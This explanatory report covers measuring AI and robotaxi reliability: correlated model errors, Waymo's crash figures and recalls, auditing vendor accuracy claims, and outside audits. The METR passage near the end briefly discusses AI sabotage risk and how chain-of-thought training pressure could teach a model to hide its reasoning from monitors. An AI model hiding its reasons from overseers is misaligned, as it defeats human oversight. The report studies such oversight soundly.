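The forecasting result is probably the least reliable guide to shared flaws. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and every forecaster faces the same outcome. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. The human figures also came from other research, so the two ranges may not be comparable. The market study has a different weakness, because its questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which models are especially likely to share. All of these studies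 measured fairly common errors, and correlations could be higher or lower among mistakes that occur once in a thousand answers.

Still, the studies agree that a panel contains much less independent evidence than its size suggests. Voting may not even beat the best model alone. In Kohli's main test, the panel scored 72.0% and the best judge 71.8%, but the best judge was clearly ahead on the other two sets of questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern with 15 models, whose majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but an operator can't simply follow the right model because it doesn't know in advance which one that is.

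### Choosing models that fail differently

Buying models from different companies doesn't reliably make their errors independent. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Begin and colleagues traced part of the problem to preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to give the kinds of answer people prefer. This stage raised the correlation between copies of one 8-billion-parameter model from 0.56 to 0.80. Telling each copy to play a different role, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, lowered the correlation in their market from 0.60 to 0.44 without a clear loss of accuracy.

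Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to predict joint failure. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well the replies from each pair of models compressed together. Text that two models build in similar ways compresses better together than apart. They adjusted for length and the mix of characters, then compared the results with the models' wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks.

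Pairs of models that wrote more differently chose the same wrong answer less often, but the association was modest, at −0.216 on a scale from −1 to 1. Once the researchers accounted for how the models wrote, differences in the meaning of the replies did not predict fewer shared errors. The researchers also used their measure to choose groups of five models. Under a majority vote, those groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 given by other equally capable groups.

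For the benefits assistant, a non-AI check such as the official benefits calculator is likely to help more than a fifth model. The calculator can be wrong too, but it isn't trained on the same web pages about pension rules as the models are. If the agency uses a second model, it should measure shared errors on its own questions and avoid calling the two models independent.

### Finding clusters in field data

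An operator can look for clustering in its records without knowing the cause. If failures happen independently at a steady rate, the variance of their daily count is about equal to its average. The *dispersion statistic* compares the two:

φ = [sum of (y − μ)² / μ] ÷ (N − k)

Here *y* is the number of failures in a period, μ is the number expected from that period's exposure, *N* is the number of periods and *k* is the number of quantities the analyst estimated to calculate μ. A φ near 1 is consistent with independent failures, and a φ well above 1 suggests clustering. Over 100 days, φ would be about 1 for the steady version of the assistant and 1 million for the clustered version.

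Pan and colleagues applied this test to California's records of disengagements, in which a test car leaves autonomous mode. They counted the 479 disengagements by month, allowing for each company's mileage and a steady trend.

| Company | Disengagements | φ | Monthly change in the rate | Can chance explain the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.03 | −2.1% | Yes |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.09 | −7.0% | Unlikely |
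| Pony AI | 43 | 2.99 | −13.6% | Unlikely |
| Zoox | 58 | 1.12 | +0.8% | Yes |

With 24 months of data, chance alone would usually keep φ between about 0.5 and 1.7. The values for Waymo and Pony AI therefore suggest clustering, while those for Cruise and Zoox do not. Clustered events contain less information than the same number of independent ones, so an analyst should multiply the standard error of the trend by √φ. Waymo's rate had seemed to be falling slightly, but after its standard error was multiplied by 1.4, the data were also consistent with no improvement. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest response is to keep monitoring rather than report progress.

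A high φ doesn't explain why events cluster. The cars might have had a faulty update, but the company might also have moved them to harder routes or changed the fleet. Analysts should check for such changes before they blame a common cause.

The statistic also grows with volume, so it is a poor way to compare services. If the assistant's daily errors varied by just 5% around 10,000, perhaps because people ask harder questions on Mondays, φ would be about 26. The same 5% variation in a service with 100 errors a day would give a φ of only about 1.25. The agency can use φ to track its own service, but outsiders would learn more from the daily error counts and the number of requests, because they could then run this test themselves and see which days stand out.

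### Figures an operator can publish

The most useful single figure is probably the number of people affected by the largest event, where an event means all the failures that one cause produces. Almost anyone can understand this figure, and months of good service don't lower it. The operator should also state how long a period the record covers. If the operator can't count the people affected, it should give a range. In the sycophancy case, for example, the best public figure was the total number of weekly users.

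A new service may have had no large event, but its operator can estimate how much damage a faulty update would do before staff stopped it. The expected number of wrong answers is

requests per hour × share of traffic on the new version × error rate during the fault × hours to halt

If an update made the assistant wrong 10% of the time and staff took four hours to stop it, a full release would produce about 167,000 wrong answers, compared with about 1,700 for a release to 1% of traffic. An outsider can check most of the inputs to this estimate by inspecting the release system and watching a drill.

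The worst-hour rate shows how intense an event was. In the Claude fault of 2025, for example, 16% of requests were misrouted in the worst hour. An hour needs a minimum number of requests to count, since one error among ten requests at 3 a.m. would give a rate of 10%. The worst-hour rate also misses events that affect a few people for months.

Google engineers developed a measure that covers both short and long events. Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *Meaningful Availability*, first calculate how much of the time a service works from each user's point of view. They then find the worst result over every window of a given length, from minutes to months. An operator can do the same with error rates. If traffic is spread evenly over the day, the two versions of the assistant would look like this:

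| Length of window | Worst error rate, steady version | Worst error rate, clustered version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.12% | 10% |
| 1 day | 0.10% | 10% |
| 1 week | 0.10% | 1.4% |
| 30 days | 0.10% | 0.33% |
| 100 days | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The last row is the ordinary error rate, which can't distinguish the two versions. The rows above it show that the failures cluster and roughly how long a cluster lasts. But Google's measure, like ordinary availability, doesn't detect wrong answers, so someone has to grade the assistant's replies. If caseworkers graded 100 random replies every hour, they would expect about 10 errors in a bad hour and one every ten hours otherwise, so they would notice the fault quickly. The grading would take 200 hours of work a day, and it still wouldn't reveal a fault that affected only a few hundred claimants with incomes near a limit.

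Time to halt measures how quickly an operator stops a fault from spreading. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed stayed down until someone repaired them. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by the evening of 29 July, more than ten days after the fault began. OpenAI finished rolling back its update about four days after full release. Its users didn't have to repair anything on their computers, though some may have acted on bad advice. Operators should therefore report when a fault began, when they noticed it, when they stopped it and when the people affected had recovered. For the agency, the last date would be when it had corrected the final claimant's case, which could be months after its engineers had fixed the software.

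By listing shared dependencies, the agency can warn people before any event occurs. It could name the assistant's model, cloud provider, rules database and security software, and state which of its backups use the same ones. A regulator could then see that five agencies rely on one model, or an insurer could see that one fault might bring claims from many customers at once. The list doesn't measure risk, since one excellent supplier may cause fewer failures than two mediocre ones. It can also help attackers, so the agency might give the full list, with version numbers, only to its regulator.

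## Waymo's robotaxi record under each measure

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs robotaxis without a human driver in several US cities. In autumn 2026, its own data showed that its cars had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. In November, California banned them from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Both the crash figure and the ban make sense when the record is measured by rate, count, severity and joint failure.

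### The crash rate and its baseline

Waymo's safety data page reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death than its human baseline, over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The previous edition, which covered 220 million miles up to March, reported 94% fewer.

Waymo builds the human baseline from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the areas where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. For crashes with any injury, it also raises the human crash rate, because an estimated 32% of these crashes go unreported to the police. Without this adjustment for underreporting, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for serious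 injuries.

The baseline counts crashed vehicles per mile because Waymo's rate counts each robotaxi involved in a crash. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing Waymo's rate with the 1.9 figure would make the robotaxis look almost twice as bad as they are.

The 95% reduction is based on very few events. Waymo estimates that it had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies three crashes when about 58 were expected. The exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for its rates gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes for a count of three. If we treat the baseline as exact, the true reduction is therefore between about 85% and 99%, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

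That interval doesn't cover mistakes in classifying crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to 90%.

Results for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there. In Atlanta, the baseline predicts only about two serious crashes over the 8.6 million miles Waymo drove, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none.

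### What the insurance institute found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, described its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the crash reports that self-driving companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police.

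Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. With only 64 crashes, chance alone gives a range of roughly 59% to 75% for that reduction. Different assumptions about how many crashes people report would move the estimate further.

For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The agreement is reassuring, although IIHS also relied on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied. The two sources differ much more by city:

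| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human baseline | Difference according to Waymo | Difference in police-reportable crashes according to IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | Not studied |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

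Waymo's own rate varies fairly little between cities, while the human baseline in San Francisco is more than three times the one in Phoenix. Most of the variation in Waymo's percentage reductions therefore comes from the baseline. If Waymo compared its San Francisco rate with the Phoenix baseline, the reduction would be 66% instead of 90%. That comparison would be unfair because San Francisco's streets are harder to drive on, but it shows how much the reduction depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with.

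The −90% and −35% figures for San Francisco could both be correct. The IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property, and a robotaxi in a crowded city can avoid nearly all injuries but still have minor collisions. The IIHS data also end in 2024. The Austin result comes from a small sample because Waymo had only begun limited operation there that year.

Another objection is that the human baseline includes drunk drivers and old cars, while Waymo's vehicles are new. Waymo's study with the insurer Swiss Re, which covers insurance claims over 25 million miles, partly answers this. Claims for bodily injury were 92% lower than for all human drivers, and 90% lower than for drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo says it can't yet calculate a local crash rate for sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

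### Crashes that happened and crashes avoided

Waymo publishes the number of crashes it estimates it has avoided. Together with the percentage reductions, those numbers give the crashes that occurred and the crashes that the baseline predicts:

| Outcome | Occurred | Expected from human drivers | Estimated as avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 55 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 357 |
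| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 841 |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added up. Only the crashes that occurred are observed, and outsiders can look them up in the federal reports. The other two columns come from a model of what human drivers would have done. For example, without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the estimate of 841 avoided injury crashes would fall to about 513, while the 183 that occurred would stay the same.

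The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected. They had seven with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. The improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the total includes those in which another driver hit a robotaxi from behind.

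Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles between the end of March and the end of June, or 4 million a week. At the present injury-crash rate, they would have two or three injury crashes a week, or about 140 a year. Waymo warns that the count will grow with its mileage.

### Why deaths are hard to judge

Most crashes that Waymo reports are minor. Among those that didn't involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41% changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour, which usually means a dent or a scratch. Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's mileage provides little evidence of how often they occur.

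The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, calculated how far robotaxis would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. He assumed one fatal crash per 100 million miles for human drivers, so the rule of three requires 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. At five to seven miles a ride, it would have needed 17 to 23 years to drive that far.

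The 300-million-mile figure still holds, but the 20-year estimate is out of date. At 4 million miles a week, driving that distance takes about 75 weeks, and Waymo's total would have passed it around August 2026.

Mileage alone doesn't answer the question, because the calculation assumes no fatal crashes and Waymo's cars have been in some. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several vehicles stopped in traffic, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The robotaxi was not at fault, but the crash still counts because the human baseline also includes vehicles that someone else hit. One fatal crash raises the distance needed to about 474 million miles, and two raise it to about 630 million.

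Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference in deaths. It therefore includes deaths in the "serious injury or worse" category and gives no separate count. Koopman called the company's earlier message that it was already saving lives "hype". A 95% drop in serious crashes makes a lower death rate likely, but the size of any reduction is unknown.

Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about familiar kinds of crash, but it can't reveal new kinds that only a robotaxi would cause.

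Koopman's calculation also assumes that software updates never introduce a new defect. He thought this unrealistic, and Waymo's experience with school buses supports him.

### The San Francisco blackout

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how Waymo's cars can fail together. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo says they got through about 7,000 dark lights that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the requests piled up, and cars waiting for an answer blocked streets.

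This can happen quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that remote workers can answer 100 requests a minute and 90 arrive, so nobody waits long. If a blackout raises arrivals to 120 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute, even though the software in each car is no worse than before. After an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 12 minutes.

The relevant figures for this failure are the largest number of cars stuck at the same time and how long they stayed stuck. The success rate at dark lights may have been very high, but it doesn't measure this failure, and neither does the crash rate unless someone hits a stopped car. Waymo could test its capacity in advance by simulating a citywide blackout, since a test with one car and one dark light would never produce a queue.

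### School buses and one software release

The school-bus failures came from a shared software update. US drivers must generally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update, released in August 2025, changed how the cars predicted what others on the road would do. After this change, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would drive on while the lights were still flashing.

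Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, dates the software's wide release to mid-September and the first known failure to 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October and finished installing a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known failure. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

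NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025 over a single incident. Because the fleet drove about 2 million miles a week, the agency judged it very likely that there had been others. This was a sensible use of exposure, and it proved right. Topka, director of NHTSA's defects office, later asked Waymo about 19 incidents documented in Austin.

The failure rate for these incidents should be the number of violations divided by the number of times a robotaxi encountered a stopped school bus. Dividing by miles would not give a useful rate, because most miles don't include such an encounter. Nineteen violations would be an appalling record over 200 encounters, but might be better than human drivers manage over 20,000.

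The problem continued after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, among others. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix.

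Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that a query is not a finding that the fix failed, and that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March.

The failure rate per mile could have fallen sharply even though most incidents came after the fix, because Waymo's cars drove much farther in that period. Eight weeks passed between the first known failure and the end of the repair, compared with almost a year between the repair and the query. At 2 to 4 million miles a week, the cars drove roughly six to twelve times as far in the second period. Even if the rate did fall sharply, NHTSA would have good reason to ask why cars with the repaired software were still passing school buses.

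### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo's freeway incidents also came in clusters. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more entered zones there on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added some safeguards. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled the software and began to reopen freeways to its cars on 25 June.

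Twelve of those 13 entries happened on two days. Human drivers also miss closure signs, but Waymo's cars share software, so one car after another can misread the same closure.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) describes one event on 5 November in which three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. In another incident, a robotaxi tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

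California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department found that the cars kept entering active construction zones despite corrective measures and restrictions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had been available: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

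Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy. The second concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a robotaxi had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for the second recall on 6 November.

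### Why the vehicle counts differ

News reports give different vehicle counts for these events, mostly because each filing covers a particular set of cars on a particular date. The table includes the recall described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed after an empty robotaxi drove into floodwater.

| Subject | Date | Vehicles | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
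| School buses, recall | December 2025 | 3,067 | Driverless cars with the fifth-generation system and the faulty release |
| Flooded roads, recall | May 2026 | 3,791 | Driverless cars with the fifth- or sixth-generation system |
| Freeway construction zones, recall | June 2026, updated in July | 3,871 | Fifth-generation cars able to drive themselves on freeways |
| School buses, recall query | November 2026 | 2,895 | Cars under review for whether the fix worked |
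| Closed lanes and manual traffic control, recalls | November 2026 | 4,488 | Apparently the whole driverless fleet, in each recall |

The query covers 172 fewer cars than the recall it reviews, possibly because Waymo has retired some. The 4,488 figure comes from Rivers. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes a report that gave 3,871 for the November recalls. The earlier freeway recall has the same number, so someone may have copied it from there.

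These numbers can't be added together, because the same car can appear in every row. Each number shows how many cars a fault could affect, not how often it occurred. A recall covers every car with the affected software, even those that have never malfunctioned, so the school-bus recall listed 3,067 vehicles but only 12 citations.

### Whether the crash rate contradicts the ban

Waymo's crash rate and California's finding are compatible because they cover different roads and failures. The human baseline leaves out freeways, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Waymo's figures also end in June, before the incidents that led to the ban. And a robotaxi that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds miles to the crash rate calculation but no crash.

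Waymo correctly emphasises that the incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. That is relevant, but 11 entries into closed lanes are too few to show that such entries are safe. Even if the entries were independent, a collision rate of nearly one in four would be consistent with seeing no collisions in 11 entries. The DMV based its decision on repeated incursions into places where, in its words, "construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". A severity scale based on the harm that could plausibly follow would also rate such an entry as serious, whatever the outcome.

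Waymo could fairly answer that human drivers also enter closed lanes and illegally pass school buses, and that a ban sends some passengers back to human drivers. Its safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall. A similar baseline for closed lanes would help show whether the ban makes freeways safer overall. The comparison would still need to account for clustering, since several robotaxis entering the same work zone in one day may put the same crew at risk each time.

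Waymo's conduct suggests that it, too, sees no contradiction between a good safety record and a recall. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company as proud of its record with pedestrians even as it announced a recall because its cars should have behaved better. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that California's restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems. To show that it has, Waymo would need to report how many closed lanes its cars encountered in tests and how many they entered. Another quarter of good crash figures from city streets wouldn't be enough.

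## Checking a published claim

Outsiders can check much of Waymo's record because the federal government collects crash reports and Waymo publishes its mileage. They have far less data on most AI services. Suppose the company that built the benefits assistant offers it to a second government as "99.9% accurate, no serious incidents", and that government hires an auditor to test the claim before signing a contract.

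### Testing "99.9% accurate, no serious incidents"

The auditor first asks for the number of failures behind the percentage, the exposure, the period and the version of the system. The company answers that its staff graded answers to 5,000 test questions in March and found five wrong. It has replaced the model twice since then. It counts an event as a serious incident only if a court or regulator has ruled against the company, which hasn't happened in the past year. The accuracy figure therefore describes a model that is no longer in use, and the rest of the claim could be true even if hundreds of claimants had lost their homes.

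If the company won't answer, archived copies of its website may show that the same 99.9% figure has stayed up through several model changes. Arithmetic can also rule out some figures. For example, a test of 500 questions can't give 99.9%, because one error gives a score of 99.8% and no errors give 100%. The smallest test that could give 99.9% after rounding has 667 questions.

The auditor next recomputes the interval. With five errors in 5,000 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.23%. At 10 million requests a day, that means roughly 3,200 to 23,000 wrong answers, assuming the test questions resemble real ones. For serious incidents, the auditor needs to know how many conversations someone has checked, because a count of zero is not evidence about the rate if nobody looked. If staff read 20,000 random conversations and found no serious harm, the rule of three gives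 an upper bound of 1,500 incidents a day.

She then has her own graders label a random sample without seeing the company's labels. Because errors are rare, they should spend most of their time on answers that the company marked as right. If they find three errors among 1,000 of those answers, the full test probably contained about 15 errors that the company missed. Adding the original five gives 20, or 0.4%, which is four times the company's figure. The interval is wide, from about 0.16% to 0.98%, but even the low end is above the company's 0.1%.

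She also needs a sample of live traffic, and the company could remove bad conversations before she draws it. To prevent this, the company can send her a cryptographic hash of the log, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. She then chooses the random numbers that select the sample. The hash doesn't prove the log was complete to begin with, so she should compare its total with another record, such as the cloud provider's bills.

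The auditor can plant failures to test whether the company would notice a serious error. She can write 100 wrong answers of different kinds and add them to a copy of the traffic that the detector reads, so that no claimant sees them. With senior managers' consent, she can also test the complaints process by having 20 people file realistic complaints about a lost benefit. Suppose only four reach the incident register. If a fifth of such cases reach the register, a year with no entries is still consistent with up to 15 real ones (3 ÷ 0.2).

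Outside records may contain failures that the company never heard about. For benefits, they include tribunal appeals, ombudsman cases, charities' files and news reports. Two separate lists can even give an estimate of the total. If one list has *a* cases, another has *b*, and *m* cases appear on both, the total is about

ab / m

Suppose an ombudsman has 60 cases of harm from the assistant, a legal advice charity has 50, and six appear on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 6 = 500 cases, although the two organisations know of only 104 between them. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. If the charity sends its clients to the ombudsman, more cases will appear on both lists and the estimate will be too low.

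Finally, the auditor compares the claim with earlier versions to see whether the company has changed what it counts or what it divides by.

| Step | What public information allows | What needs the company's logs or help |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the numbers | Reading reports, contracts and archived web pages | Unpublished test results and the version history |
| Recompute the interval | The whole calculation, if the company has published its counts | The counts, if it hasn't |
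| Relabel a sample | Asking the assistant new questions and grading the replies | A random sample of real requests |
| Plant known failures | Very little | Access to what the detector reads, and to the incident register |
| Compare outside records | Searching court rulings and news reports | Matching each case to a conversation |
| Look for changed definitions | Comparing old and new reports | Grading one sample under both definitions |

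An auditor without logs can show that a claim is vague, out of date or arithmetically impossible. She can also measure the error rate on questions she writes herself, but not on the questions claimants ask.

### Ways of gaming a metric

An operator can improve a published figure without improving the system. Some changes that do this have innocent explanations, but each has a check that works whatever the operator's motive.

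| Change | Example from the benefits assistant | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Dilute the denominator | Counting "hello" and "thank you" as requests doubles the total and halves the error rate | Recalculate per application |
| Narrow the definition | Errors that claimants notice and correct stop counting | Grade one sample under both definitions |
| Shrink the scope | Pension questions become a "trial feature", and the company leaves them out | Compare the stated exposure with all traffic |
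| Leave cases open | Incidents still under investigation at the end of the year don't count | Ask for open cases and later revisions |
| Choose the period | The company publishes only its best quarter | Ask for every quarter |
| Train for the test | Engineers tune the assistant on the test questions | Write new questions of the same kind |

Meta's rate of mistaken removals in the third quarter of 2025 depends heavily on the denominator. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all published content, which came to more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* reports that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so roughly one removal in ten was wrong.

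Both percentages can be true because Meta removed less than 1% of all content. Similarly, false facial recognition alerts can be a small share of faces scanned but a large share of alerts.

Particle.news also reports that weekly mistakes fell by more than 90% after Meta adopted less restrictive moderation in January. A company that removes fewer posts has fewer chances to remove one wrongly, so this drop doesn't show that Meta's decisions became ten times as accurate. The measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose, which suggests that the change may also have left more rule-breaking posts online. Meta deserves credit for publishing the counts. One quarter earlier, it had claimed a cut of more than 75% in US mistakes and only promised global figures (*Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*).

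### Privacy, trade secrets and secure access

The benefits assistant's logs describe people's illnesses, debts and family disputes, so the company can't simply hand them to an auditor. Deleting names isn't enough, because a rare illness and a postcode may identify someone. But deleting more details can hide errors. If an answer about disability payments is wrong only because of the claimant's illness, a grader who can't see the illness will mark the answer as right.

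It is better to let a few auditors read complete conversations on the company's premises, using computers that can't export files, and take away only counts. For larger samples, the auditor can send a program to the data and check that the results don't identify anyone. For example, a breakdown that shows one grave error among Welsh speakers in a small town could reveal who the claimant was.

Companies also worry about trade secrets, but checking an error rate requires the failure definition, the logs and the version history, not the model's weights or training data. Companies have a stronger reason not to publish how a detector works, since someone who knows exactly what triggers a flag can avoid triggering it. The auditor can examine the detector in private and publish only its measured recall.

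*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar arrangements for the most advanced AI companies. A few auditors could see the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and AI tools could summarise what the company can't share directly. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing firms and AI companies.

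Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues describe the lowest level as the peak of current practice and consider the top two not yet feasible. An "independently audited" badge therefore means little unless it states the level. Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to a system can make an audit misleading within days or weeks, so the badge should have an expiry condition.

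### What EY checked at Meta

The accounting firm EY examined the internal controls and calculations behind Meta's content moderation figures for the last quarter of 2021. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, EY had full access to the necessary data and documents and to dozens of employees. Meta (2022) also reported computing each metric at least twice with separate programs.

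In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), EY concluded that Meta had designed suitable controls and calculated the metrics fairly, in all material respects. This opinion provides useful assurance against missing data, faulty code and invented totals.

However, EY gave no assurance about Meta's rules or how Meta identified and labelled violating content. Meta says that at least two people label each item in its prevalence samples and a third settles disagreements, but it says this in an appendix on which EY expressed no opinion. Meta could have added up the labels correctly even if reviewers had mislabelled half the hate speech they saw.

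Outsiders can't fill this gap from the published totals. Meta took action on 17.4 million pieces of content on Facebook as hate speech that quarter and restored 293,000, equal to 1.7% of the actions. That ratio isn't the rate of wrongful removals, because it leaves out mistakes Meta never discovered, and some of the restored posts may have been removed in an earlier quarter. Relabeling a sample of removals would give a much better estimate.

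A similar audit of the benefits agency could confirm that 70,000 recorded errors in 70 million requests is a rate of 0.1%, but it wouldn't show whether caseworkers had recognised all the errors in their sample. EY also warned against assuming that controls which worked in one period would keep working later, so Meta's figures for 2026 would need their own audit.

### What METR checked at Anthropic

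In 2025, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low but disagreed with parts of the argument.

METR received the full report, an internal review, some test data and written answers to its questions. It compared the full report with the public version and found that Anthropic had marked its redactions accurately and had good reasons for them. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on.

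One question about that list led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to hide its reasons. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

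Other checks were weaker. METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published the review. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own dataset, but decided with Anthropic's researchers that the dataset didn't match the behaviour the monitors were meant to catch. It recommended that Anthropic test the monitors on deliberately misaligned models or on incidents that people had identified.

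Anthropic could review the text before publication to protect confidential information, and it made no changes. METR's review is good evidence about whether the argument made sense, given what Anthropic disclosed, but a company determined to mislead its reviewers might have succeeded. METR also didn't estimate how often Claude fails in ordinary use.

METR was more independent in one respect for its later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, because the participating companies had no right to approve what it published about the industry. METR still cautioned that it hadn't designed the pilot project to provide robust accountability. The project assessed risks from companies' internal use of AI, so it didn't audit error rates among customers.

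In November 2026, OpenAI began a programme that could come closer. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors of OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The protocols cover secure access on site, discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. An auditor of deployment figures would need the same arrangements, plus the right to draw a random sample of traffic and plant failures in it.

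### Why incident databases don't give rates

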